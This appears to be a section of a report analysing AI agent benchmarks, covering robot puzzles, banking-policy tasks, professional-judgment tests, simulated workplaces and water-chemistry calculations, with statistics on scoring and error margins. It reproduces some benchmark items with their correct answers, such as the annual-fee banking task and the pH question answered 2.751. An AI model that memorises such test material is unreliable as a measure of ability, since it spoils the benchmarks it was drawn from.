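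Telling the agent the exact state helped with some kinds of steps much more than others. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed in the repeated Standard run by the kind of step that had gone wrong. They also gave the agent a second attempt with no new information, to see how many failures would disappear by chance. When the failed step required precision, such as a tight fit, the agent solved 19% of the tasks on the plain second attempt, 21% with the exact state, and 36% with restarts. When the step was coarser, such as putting an object into a container, it solved 14% on the plain second attempt and 34% with the exact state.

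Most of the other studies lack a control like this second attempt, and such a control matters most for single-run comparisons such as the telecom one. The robot study has its own limitation, because each agent attempted each test only once. The scaffold also made a large difference. Given the same information, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the 456 Standard tasks in Codex and 22% in Claude Code.

SWE-bench agents have something like unlimited restarts, because they can edit code, run it and undo the edit with almost no effort. This lets them discover information much more easily than a robot that drops a part and can't start again. So the robot results are a poor guide to how far SWE-bench scores would fall if its agents received less information.

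#### Information that works only in combination

*RoboARC*, a related benchmark of physical puzzles, shows why adding one piece of information at a time can be misleading. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) picked 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved with privileged information but failed without it. They returned the missing information piece by piece, running each puzzle three times in each condition.

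With only its own sensors, the agent solved 24.4% of the runs. Telling it the position and orientation of each part added 4.4 points, and telling it the parts' shapes and where to grip them added 13.3. Providing both added 35.6 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Either kind of information alone is of limited use because guiding a part through a narrow gap requires knowing both its shape and where it is.

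Someone who had tested only the positions would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The same could happen in a test of professional knowledge, for example if a formula is useless without the convention for its units. So a small drop after removing one document doesn't prove that the agent didn't need it.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The extra gain from combining the two kinds of information is 17.8 points, with a standard error of 9, so the 95% margin of error is about as large as the gain. The choice of puzzles also guaranteed a gap between the conditions, and the agent solved 24.4% of them on its own, which suggests that some of the original failures were bad luck. On the full set of 90 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 86% with privileged information and 43% without.

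Measurements from the runs support the finding about positions. The agents' best estimates of a part's position had a median error of 1.5 millimetres, so giving them exact positions added little to what they had already worked out from the cameras. Their best estimates of how far a part extended were off by a median of 13.9 millimetres on the worst side, and many of the puzzles leave only a few millimetres of clearance.

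## Benchmarks that require specialist or unstated knowledge

SkillsBench gave agents specialist guidance and measured how much it helped. Other benchmarks leave out information that the task requires and test whether the agent can make up for it. These benchmarks are all called professional or domain-specific, but they test different abilities. One is looking up information, as when a bank clerk checks a manual for the policy on fee waivers. Another is recalling specialist knowledge, as when a triage nurse remembers which symptoms suggest sepsis. A third is noticing a relevant fact unprompted, as when a manager writing a routine improvement plan for an employee notices that the employee once sued a former employer. An agent may do well at one of these and badly at another, so a low score is hard to interpret without knowing which ability the benchmark tests.

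### Looking up a bank's rules

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench, a customer-service test, with 97 tasks at a fictional bank. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to change the bank's database. It starts with 14 tools and has to find the bank's rules in 698 short documents. Another 51 tools are mentioned only in these documents, and the agent can't use them until it has found their names. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average.

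Language models wrote most of the documents. They first filled a structured database with products, fees and limits, then turned its entries into help articles and internal procedures, which keeps the facts consistent across documents. The researchers wrote the tasks with a model's help and listed the documents each one needs. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked the lists and the expected results, and worked through at least one valid solution to each task by hand. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but doesn't measure how often a bank employee would solve them on the first attempt.

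A simulated customer can also cause a task to fail, for example by inventing personal details, but annotators found errors that serious in only 4 of 194 conversations.

#### A worked example: the annual fee

In one task, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank has an internal procedure for such requests, and the agent has to find it and follow it:

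1. The agent confirms the customer's identity and records that it has done so.
2. It checks whether anything prevents the closure, such as a disputed transaction, a replacement card on its way or an unpaid balance. The customer owes $75 and agrees to pay it from a checking account.
3. It checks whether the customer has tried to close the card within the past year. If so, the bank makes no offer to keep the customer.
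4. It asks for the reason and records it as the annual fee.
5. The procedure allows a one-year fee waiver for anyone who has been a customer for at least two years. This customer opened the account three years ago, so the agent offers the waiver, the customer accepts, and the agent adds it to the account with the correct expiry date.

The reference solution takes 15 tool calls, seven of which only unlock tools named in the documents. A program then compares the final database with the expected result. The card should still be open, with the balance paid, the reason recorded and the waiver in place, so an agent fails if it closes the card as the customer asked.

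Someone who has worked at another bank might guess that a retention offer exists, but could not know that this bank requires two years, because the rule is private to the company, like the customer weights in the telecom study.

#### Finding the rules and applying them

Shi and colleagues also ran an oracle setting, in which the prompt contained exactly the documents each task needs. The agents in the table that had to search did so by running commands on a folder of documents.

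| Model | Agent searches for the documents | Prompt contains the needed documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% |

Supplying the documents eliminated about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's, so most of the difficulty lies in applying the rules. The needed documents total only about 5,000 tokens per task, so the remaining failures are unlikely to result from too much text.

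General knowledge of banking is almost useless for these tasks. Without any documents, the models passed only about 2% of them on average, which is about the share made up by the two tasks that only check whether an agent invents an answer. The models also had trouble using the information when the prompt contained all 698 documents. The best score was then about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching.

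A careful clerk in any industry would avoid many of these mistakes. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. Agents often handle the requests in the order given, so the increase is rejected. In another task, the customer claims that the bank has approved a dispute that the system shows is still under review, and many agents pay out without checking.

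Scores have risen since the benchmark's release in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5. This model needed 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. It passed only 20.6% of the tasks in all four attempts. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. The rise from 37.4% to 51.3% partly reflects repairs to the test, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a corrected version of the tasks and the grader in August.

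Newer models still have trouble with supplied documents in another benchmark, GDP.pdf. It comes from the data company Surge AI and tests models on questions about long professional documents, with answers graded against 1,275 criteria written by experts. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, met all of a task's criteria on only 33.2% of tasks.

### Noticing what kind of problem it is

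In KWBench, Maloo gives the model every fact it needs, in the prompt or in attached files, but no hint of what kind of problem it faces. Of the 223 tasks, 185 come from real professional incidents, such as takeover offers, salary negotiations and boardroom disputes. While preparing the files, Maloo found notes that revealed the answer, including a contract summary that called some terms "Surprisingly loose", and replaced them with the raw terms.

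One task asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who is technically strong but drives colleagues away. The files mention that the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who understands three critical systems. According to Maloo, these facts mean that an ordinary coaching document could become evidence in a lawsuit. If the plan asks the engineer to take part in code reviews, for example, the engineer can later argue that colleagues refused to cooperate. A good plan therefore sets goals that the engineer can meet alone and that anyone can verify, and requires documentation of the three systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

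The scoring makes such zeros common. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" criteria and five "ideal" ones. Failing any mandatory criterion gives a score of zero. Otherwise:

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

Here *g* is the share of good-to-have criteria that the answer meets, and *i* is the share of ideal ones. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately as a yes-or-no question.

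Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 21.1%. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so its failed answers could look quite professional. The paper's pass rates by category appear to count a task as solved if any of eight leading models solved it, since the figures don't add up otherwise. On that reading, the models together solved at least half the tasks in ordinary work such as research planning and financial analysis, but no more than 39% in any category that depends on other people's hidden motives or incentives.

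It is less clear that these failures show a lack of professional judgment. Three language models drafted the criteria and Maloo made the final selection. Practitioners checked whether the scenarios and the expert reasoning were realistic, but nobody measured how often practitioners would pass. Requiring every mandatory criterion to be met could fail many of them. An expert who met each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵). Errors by the judge compound in the same way. Some criteria are also open to dispute, such as the one that forbids feedback from colleagues in the engineer's plan.

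Maloo argues that the models know the relevant concepts, since they explain them correctly when asked directly, but fail to apply them. Maloo acknowledges that the paper lacks the experiment that would test this, which is to repeat the KWBench tasks with a hint about the type of problem. The hint would serve the same purpose as supplying the right documents did in the banking tasks. If scores rose sharply, the models' weakness would be in noticing the problem, and if they didn't, the models could not solve the problem even with the hint.

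### Constraints that the user never mentions

The 205 scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* are everyday iPhone tasks, so an agent doesn't need professional experience to notice what matters. The user expects the agent to respect a need, risk or privacy concern that the prompt doesn't mention, and the agent can discover the relevant facts by looking around the phone.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. Pairing and connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but the phone sends different sound to each ear and its volume balance is set far to the right. The agent also has to turn on mono audio, which plays the same sound in both ears, and centre the balance. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it. In the run shown in the paper, the agent checked the audio settings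 unprompted and got everything right in eight steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a written description of every setting and action, and GPT-5.2 judges the result against a list of conditions. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the conditions in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual conditions on average, so many of its failures were only partial. Agents often failed because they acted on what they could see at first without looking for more information, such as a calendar conflict.

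Two experts reviewed each scenario to make sure that the unstated requirement was discoverable and that other people would share the expectation. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. This guarantees that each scenario is solvable but removes the easy ones, so 48.3% doesn't measure how often an agent would fail an ordinary user. The agents also couldn't ask questions, although in real life asking "Do you want to hear the same sound in both ears?" might be the most sensible response.

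These scenarios test considerateness more than expertise. A low score supports the criticism that benchmarks such as SWE-bench and WebArena make the user's wishes too explicit, but not the separate criticism that they require too little specialist knowledge.

### Professional work, judged by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is closer to what most people would call expert work. It contains 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and each based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. Other people reviewed every task at least three times.

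An expert in the same occupation scores a model by comparing its work with the human professional's, without being told which is which. At launch, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest figure for any model. The comparisons were not always blind, because Grok's output sometimes included its name.

#### The cost and reliability of expert grading

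Expert grading is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks on which they report results, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. They also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is close, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

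Experts disagree, so a single verdict is unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The new experts preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the professional's, and about 29% of the ratings called it unusable or worse. The result of a comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the work is usable or correct.

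Appearance also affects the results. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files and fix their formatting removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points, although the prompt added no knowledge of the 44 occupations.

OpenAI has published the prompts and supporting files for the 220 tasks and keeps the other 1,100 private. This makes contamination less likely, but outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for the kinds of faults that audits found in SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis also uses private tasks, testing agents on 120 from the legal-AI company Harvey. Three judges check each document against a list of criteria, but outsiders can't check whether those criteria reflect good legal practice.

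#### How much GDPval's prompts supply

GDPval's prompts leave little unstated. In an example on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, the task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, in the role of an audio technician. The prompt specifies where each musician stands, which instruments need a special connection box, what each musician wants to hear, and which direction to number the loudspeakers in. The task still requires knowledge of the vocabulary and a clear drawing, but the technician who wrote the prompt has already made most of the professional decisions.

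Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's prompts give the full context, whereas people at work often have to figure out what the task is, and that it excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten know-how, private software or talking to colleagues. Epoch AI likewise describes the tasks as "well-specified". GDPval asks agents to produce a broad and realistic range of work, but the critics' complaint about supplied information applies to it as well.

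In another experiment, the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing directions to specific data in the files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Some of the drop may have come from the missing format details, which even a skilled professional could only guess. The experiment doesn't distinguish wrong guesses about format from poor professional judgment, and neither does the SWE-bench Pro experiment.

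Newer rankings compare models with one another. On Artificial Analysis' version, which lets agents run commands and browse the web, the three highest-rated models are Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). They are effectively tied, because the ratings have a margin of error of about 26 points. The ratings are relative to one DeepSeek model, which is fixed at 1600, so they don't show whether a model's work is as good as a professional's.

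### Simulated workplaces

Hospitals and nuclear plants don't let researchers test agents on their live systems. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces such systems with a language model that simulates them. When the agent calls a tool, for example to see which hospital rooms are free, the simulator makes up a response that fits a written description of the workplace. This let the benchmark cover 382 tasks across 100 scenarios in 65 fields. GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 72.3%.

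Language models also generated the tasks, the reference documents on each profession and the scoring criteria. The researchers ran each task several times and discarded those that agents always or never completed. Using language models is much cheaper than hiring professionals, but the benchmark then mostly tests agents on knowledge that language models already have. An error that models share about customs or nursing could also end up in the task, the simulator and the criteria at once.

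The choice of simulator affects scores enormously. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulators.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
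| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

The Gemini and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight agents (85.7%) in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, and note that the four reversals involve agents in the middle of the table with similar scores. However, one reversal was large. Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10.2 points with the Gemini simulator and lost by 2.3 with the Qwen simulator.

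The GPT-5.2 simulator cut the average score by more than half but kept much of the ranking. It put 21 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order as the Gemini simulator, reversed six and produced one tie, based on the published scores. An OccuBench score is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed in a real hospital, but better evidence of which of two agents is stronger if their scores are far apart.

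Two examples show how a simulator can make a good agent fail. In an emergency-department task, the agent had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. The GPT-5.2 simulator invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of them, which the criteria marked as wrong. In another task, the agent had to process a return, but the simulator refused it because the 30-day return window listed in the order record had expired. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule because the task description included no date check. But a real returns system might well refuse too, so the simulator may have made the task impossible by being more realistic.

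Simulation makes it easy to test whether an agent notices missing data. When Hu and colleagues made some tool calls return an obvious error, the average score of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 62.6%. When the calls returned incomplete data with no warning, the average fell to 53.4%. An agent can retry after an error message, but to notice that part of a patient record is missing, it has to know what a complete record looks like.

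### The objection about remembered workflows

*AgentEscapeBench* raises the objection that a model may already know the workflow, which applies to professional benchmarks too. An agent may repeat the standard steps for handling a complaint or fixing a bug without being able to work out a new procedure. The objection seems to apply most strongly to OccuBench, because language models generated both its tasks and its workplaces.

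*AgentEscapeBench* instead uses 270 escape-room puzzles. A program links tools and objects so that later steps need the output of earlier ones, and a language model adds a story with clues. The agent can't follow a known workflow because each puzzle has its own. The program also calculates the correct answer, so scoring needs no judge. In the easiest puzzles, which have five linked parts, people succeeded 98.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 90.0%. With 25 parts, people succeeded 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 60.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.3%.

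These results show that models lose track of long chains of steps more easily than people do. Because the study has no familiar tasks of the same length for comparison, it can't show whether models rely on remembered workflows in familiar fields. The experiment that disguised SWE-bench's code is more direct evidence of such reliance, since scores fell although the problems stayed the same.

The best reply to the objection is that remembering workflows is a large part of expertise. A hospital wants a nurse who already knows the triage procedure and doesn't have to work it out for each patient. A benchmark needs to check whether the agent departs from the usual procedure when the facts require it. KWBench does this with the engineer's improvement plan, where the standard document is the wrong answer.

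In one of the banking tasks, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and then open a new savings account. The bank refuses a business account to anyone with a closed account. It also won't open a savings account unless the customer has a checking account that is at least 14 days old, and apart from the one being closed, this customer's only other checking account is 12 days old. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before it closes anything, and explain why to a customer who objects.

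Neither a memorized workflow nor years of experience at another bank would produce that order. Inventing the bank's rules protects the test from memorization, but it also means the test measures very little of what bankers know. A test of a field's real knowledge has to use facts and methods that experts share, and these are likely to be in the training data.

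## Benchmarks that require correct calculation

Calculation is a useful basis for a specialist test because the answer to a new problem is not in the training data, even if the methods are. For example, a model trained on every water chemistry textbook may still be unable to give the pH of a particular mixture to three decimal places. A program can also check a number against a reference, without the panels of experts that GDPval needs.

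A numerical answer with quantitative grounding takes five steps:

1. Choose a method that fits the problem.
2. Obtain valid inputs, in the right units.
3. Run the calculation or simulation.
4. Find the result in the output.
5. Report the quantity that the question asks for.

In WebArena's map task, the website calculates the travel times and the agent only has to read and report them. PHREEQC-MCQ-200 requires all five steps. Zhang and colleagues derived its 200 questions from 21 scenarios by water chemistry experts. Each scenario describes one set-up, such as a mineral dissolving in a solution, and can supply up to 19 questions about different results of the same simulation. The agent has to write the input file itself and reach an answer within 24 steps.

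### A worked example: acid in water

One question asks for the pH after a first dose of sulfuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745, and the correct answer is 2.751. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, traces how an agent running on GPT-5.1 handled it:

1. **Method.** The agent sets up an equilibrium calculation, which suits a fast reaction like this one. It needs no reaction rates and no flow through rock.
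2. **Inputs.** It specifies pure water and 0.001 moles of acid. PHREEQC assumes a kilogram of water by default. The agent also adds the keyword `charge`, which lets the program adjust the starting pH until the positive and negative charges balance.
3. **Simulation.** PHREEQC runs without errors. It writes its standard report and a second, shorter file with values that the agent asked for.
4. **Output.** The agent opens only the shorter file. This gives a pH of 6.99738 before the acid and 2.75065 after it, and the agent picks the right one.
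5. **Answer.** The agent cuts 2.75065 down to 2.750 and chooses the wrong option. The standard report, which it never opened, gives the value as 2.751.

The agent got the chemistry right, but its answer was wrong in the last digit. A simpler method would have been further off, because it assumes that every molecule of acid releases both of its hydrogen ions, which gives a pH of −log₁₀(0.002), or about 2.70. In reality, some of the second ions stay attached, and dissolved ions are slightly less active than their concentration suggests. PHREEQC accounts for both effects.

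### How close an answer has to be

Tests without answer options usually accept any number that is close enough to the reference:

|x − x*| ≤ max(a, r|x*|)

Here *x* is the agent's answer, *x** is the reference, *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* is a relative one. The relative tolerance allows larger errors in larger numbers. The absolute tolerance matters when the reference is close to zero, because even a tiny error is then a large percentage of it.

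For illustration, suppose a scorer used *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 2% for the acid question. The relative tolerance would allow an error of 0.02 × 2.751 ≈ 0.055, so the larger absolute tolerance of 0.1 would apply. The table compares this loose rule with a strict one that allows an error of just under 0.0005.

| What the agent did | Answer | Error | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the right simulation and kept all the digits | 2.75065 | 0.00035 | Pass | Pass |
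| Ran the right simulation and cut off the digits | 2.750 | 0.001 | Pass | Fail |
| Assumed that the acid releases all its hydrogen ions | 2.699 | 0.052 | Pass | Fail |
| Entered millimoles instead of moles | 5.70 | 2.95 | Fail | Fail |

Both rules reject the unit error, but the loose one accepts a wrong method because the acid happens to be very dilute. With a hundred times as much acid, the same shortcut would be off by more than 0.2 and would fail.

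A fill-in-the-blank version of the benchmark uses roughly the strict rule, with a tolerance that is usually just under half a unit of the last printed digit. This rule is fair only if every agent uses the same thermodynamic data, because a slightly different database could change the last digit of a sound calculation. All the agents in both studies used the same database.

### Accuracy with and without the simulator

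Zhang and colleagues tested six models on all 200 questions. The agents with the simulator received its report either as text or as a table of contents from which they could open sections.

| Model | No simulator, immediate answer | No simulator, step-by-step reasoning | Simulator, report as text | Simulator, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
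| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 63.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 61.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 23.5% |

Longer reasoning was a poor substitute for the simulator. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned step by step, it wrote about 140 times as much text but scored only six points higher.

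#### The guessing floor

Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, but always choosing A would score 31.5% on this benchmark, because A is the correct answer to 63 of the 200 questions. The models without the simulator favoured certain letters. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose C 101 times, although C was correct only 48 times.

A simple correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its score *s* is then:

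s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this formula, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 42.0% without the simulator corresponds to answering about 23% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-5.4's 27.0% corresponds to about 3%. Without the simulator, GPT-5.4 had a similar result on the fill-in-the-blank version, where it had to supply the number itself. It answered 1.4% of 145 questions correctly, compared with 59.3% with the simulator.

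The correction is less suitable for agents that have the simulator, because they don't guess at random after a failed calculation. GPT-5.1 often picked the option nearest to its wrong result, and that option was correct about a third of the time.

#### Questions lost when the tool was added

Every model got some questions right without the simulator but wrong with it. The table counts these losses, comparing immediate answers with the table-of-contents version. The last column gives the number of losses expected if answering correctly without the simulator were unrelated to succeeding with it. For GPT-5.2, this is 55 correct answers × a 46% failure rate ≈ 25.

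| Model | Right without the simulator | Gained with it | Lost with it | Losses expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 97 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 104 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 110 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 77 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 62 | 32 | 36 |

Many of the answers that the five models "lost" were probably lucky guesses. The models lost 99 answers in total, and chance alone would predict about 102 (last column). This seems a simpler explanation than that of Zhang and colleagues, who interpret the weaker models' losses as existing ability that the tool turned into errors. The agents' results also vary from run to run. When GPT-5.1 attempted the benchmark four times with the same tools, it got 118 of the 200 questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

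#### Faulty questions

Although an expert wrote the questions, some had the same kinds of fault that auditors found in SWE-bench. The follow-up team reran all 200 questions through PHREEQC and rejected 42 (21%), and the original author agreed that each was defective. Seventeen depended on values that changed with the program's numerical settings, nine left out units, and one had the wrong answer marked as correct. On the remaining 158 questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score with text output rose from 83.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.2's from 61.5% to 65.8%.

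### How the output reaches the agent

Zhang and colleagues first concluded that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with a table of contents because they had trouble navigating the report. To test this, the follow-up team reran all 11,007 simulations the agents had set up and compared each simulation's result with what the agent saw and answered.

The agents often didn't open the report. GPT-5.2 ignored it in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.4 in 42%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents usually relied on files they had designed themselves, as in the acid example, and these files contained more digits than the answer options. In 35 runs, GPT-5.2 read a value that rounds to the correct option but matches a wrong one if the extra digits are cut off. It chose the wrong option in 26 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 35 such runs and chose the wrong option in one.

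A second experiment kept the chemistry identical by stopping GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions. The agent then continued from that point three times with the report as text and three times with a table of contents. It answered 71.2% correctly with the text and 61.8% with the table of contents. Since it couldn't run the simulator again, the 9.4-point difference comes entirely from how it handled the output.

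Telling agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to take the answer from the standard report did. With that instruction, agents that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.4's gain is about as large as many of the gains from expert guidance in SkillsBench, even though the instruction contains no chemistry.

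The answer options make this mistake matter more than it would at work. An ordinary pH meter is accurate to about 0.01, so a geochemist would rarely care whether a solution has a pH of 2.750 or 2.751. GPT-5.4 ignored the report even more often in the fill-in-the-blank test, but the scorer accepted the extra digits.

With the table of contents, Gemini 3 Flash used up its 24 steps on 117 of the 200 questions without giving an answer. It produced only 50 answers that the scorer could read, and 47 of them were correct.

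### How precise the scores are

A score from 200 questions is only an estimate of how an agent would do on similar ones. Suppose that an agent answers 70% correctly. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0635, or about 6.4 percentage points

Questions from the same scenario are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands the set-up is likely to get several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 21 equal clusters, *m* is about 9.5. If ρ is 0.1:

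- 1 + (9.5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.85
- 6.35 × √1.85 ≈ 8.6 percentage points

The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. The 70% score, equal clusters and correlation of 0.1 are illustrative assumptions, but the result is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, GPT-5.4 averaged 73.6% per scenario, with a 95% interval from 64.0% to 82.8%.

Clustering can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Across all runs on the 158 sound questions, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.2's score by an average of 7.9 points. Resampling individual questions gives an interval from a loss of 14.9 points to a loss of 0.9, which suggests a real effect. Resampling scenarios gives an interval from a loss of 16.2 points to a gain of 1.0, which is consistent with no effect. The experiment with identical simulations is more convincing because its interval excludes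 zero under both methods.

### Scoring more than the final number

PHREEQC-MCQ-200 scores only the agent's multiple-choice answer, so an agent can pass by guessing or fail after running a correct simulation. Identifying these cases required a separate investigation. Three other benchmarks from 2026 score more of the agent's work.

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment with 1,780 scientific tools and a test, SciAgentBench, with 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. The tasks contain 1,134 sub-questions, an average of 4.4 each, and a task counts only if the agent answers all of its sub-questions correctly. GPT-5 completed 41.3% of the tasks with the tools and 32.3% without them. An agent that answered each sub-question correctly 82% of the time would score about the same as GPT-5 did with tools (0.82^4.4 ≈ 0.42), if its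 errors were independent. The researchers discarded tasks that four leading models answered correctly more than half the time on average, which partly explains the low scores.

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer and the solution separately. Many of its 410 questions about 200 videos require the agent to look up a physical property, which has to fit the object in the video before it enters the reference calculation. To estimate the kinetic energy of a moving hand, for example, an agent needs the wrist's speed, the hand's mass and the formula ½mv². With illustrative values of 0.4 kg and 3 m/s, the energy is 1.8 joules. An agent that looked up the mass of a whole arm, say 3.2 kg, would get 14.4 joules, even with the right formula and units.

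Answers in TriPhysBench earn partial credit according to how close they are to the reference answer. A language model then rates four parts of the solution: whether it uses the right quantities, whether the formula applies, whether the numerical working is valid, and whether the conclusion follows. The best answer score, 50.38% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, is therefore the average credit earned, not the share of answers that were correct. The reference answers can depend on debatable assumptions, such as how much a hand weighs. The quality review relied on language models and automatic rules.

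*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest scoring of these benchmarks. Its 98 research tasks come from published or private experimental work. Agents receive experimental data and must produce analyses, figures and conclusions. In the sample task, they decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in the stability of ruthenium oxide catalysts. A language model grades the results against a list of criteria from experts. One criterion requires the ratio between two lifetimes, 549 hours and 64.1 seconds, to within 0.1%. The correct ratio is 549 × 3,600 ÷ 64.1 ≈ 30,833. An agent that doesn't convert the hours to seconds gets 8.6 and loses the points for that criterion, but it can still earn credit on other criteria.

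| Benchmark | What it scores | Rule | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | Final answer | Correct option | 84.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| SciAgentBench | All the sub-questions in a task | Every answer correct | 41.3% (GPT-5) |
| TriPhysBench | Final answer, with a separate score for the solution | Partial credit for closeness; a language model rates the solution | 50.38% (Gemini 3.6 Flash), answers only |
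| SciWorkBench | Analyses, files and conclusions from a research workflow | Points for meeting experts' criteria, which a language model awards | 57.38 out of 100 (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) |

The benchmarks' rules differ too much for these scores to show which one is hardest. The top of the SciWorkBench ranking is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex finished only 0.07 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and it was also the judge. The judge wasn't told which agent had produced the work, but it could still have favoured results that resembled its own.

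### Specialist ability, software syntax and output handling

The best evidence of specialist ability in these benchmarks is how often an agent sets up a correct simulation. On the PHREEQC questions with numerical answers, using text output, at least one simulation produced the correct value in 53% of GPT-5.1's runs, 65% of GPT-5.2's and 74% of GPT-5.4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87% with the table of contents. When the correct value appeared in the text output, the GPT models answered correctly 94–99% of the time, so most of the difference between them arises before they read any results.

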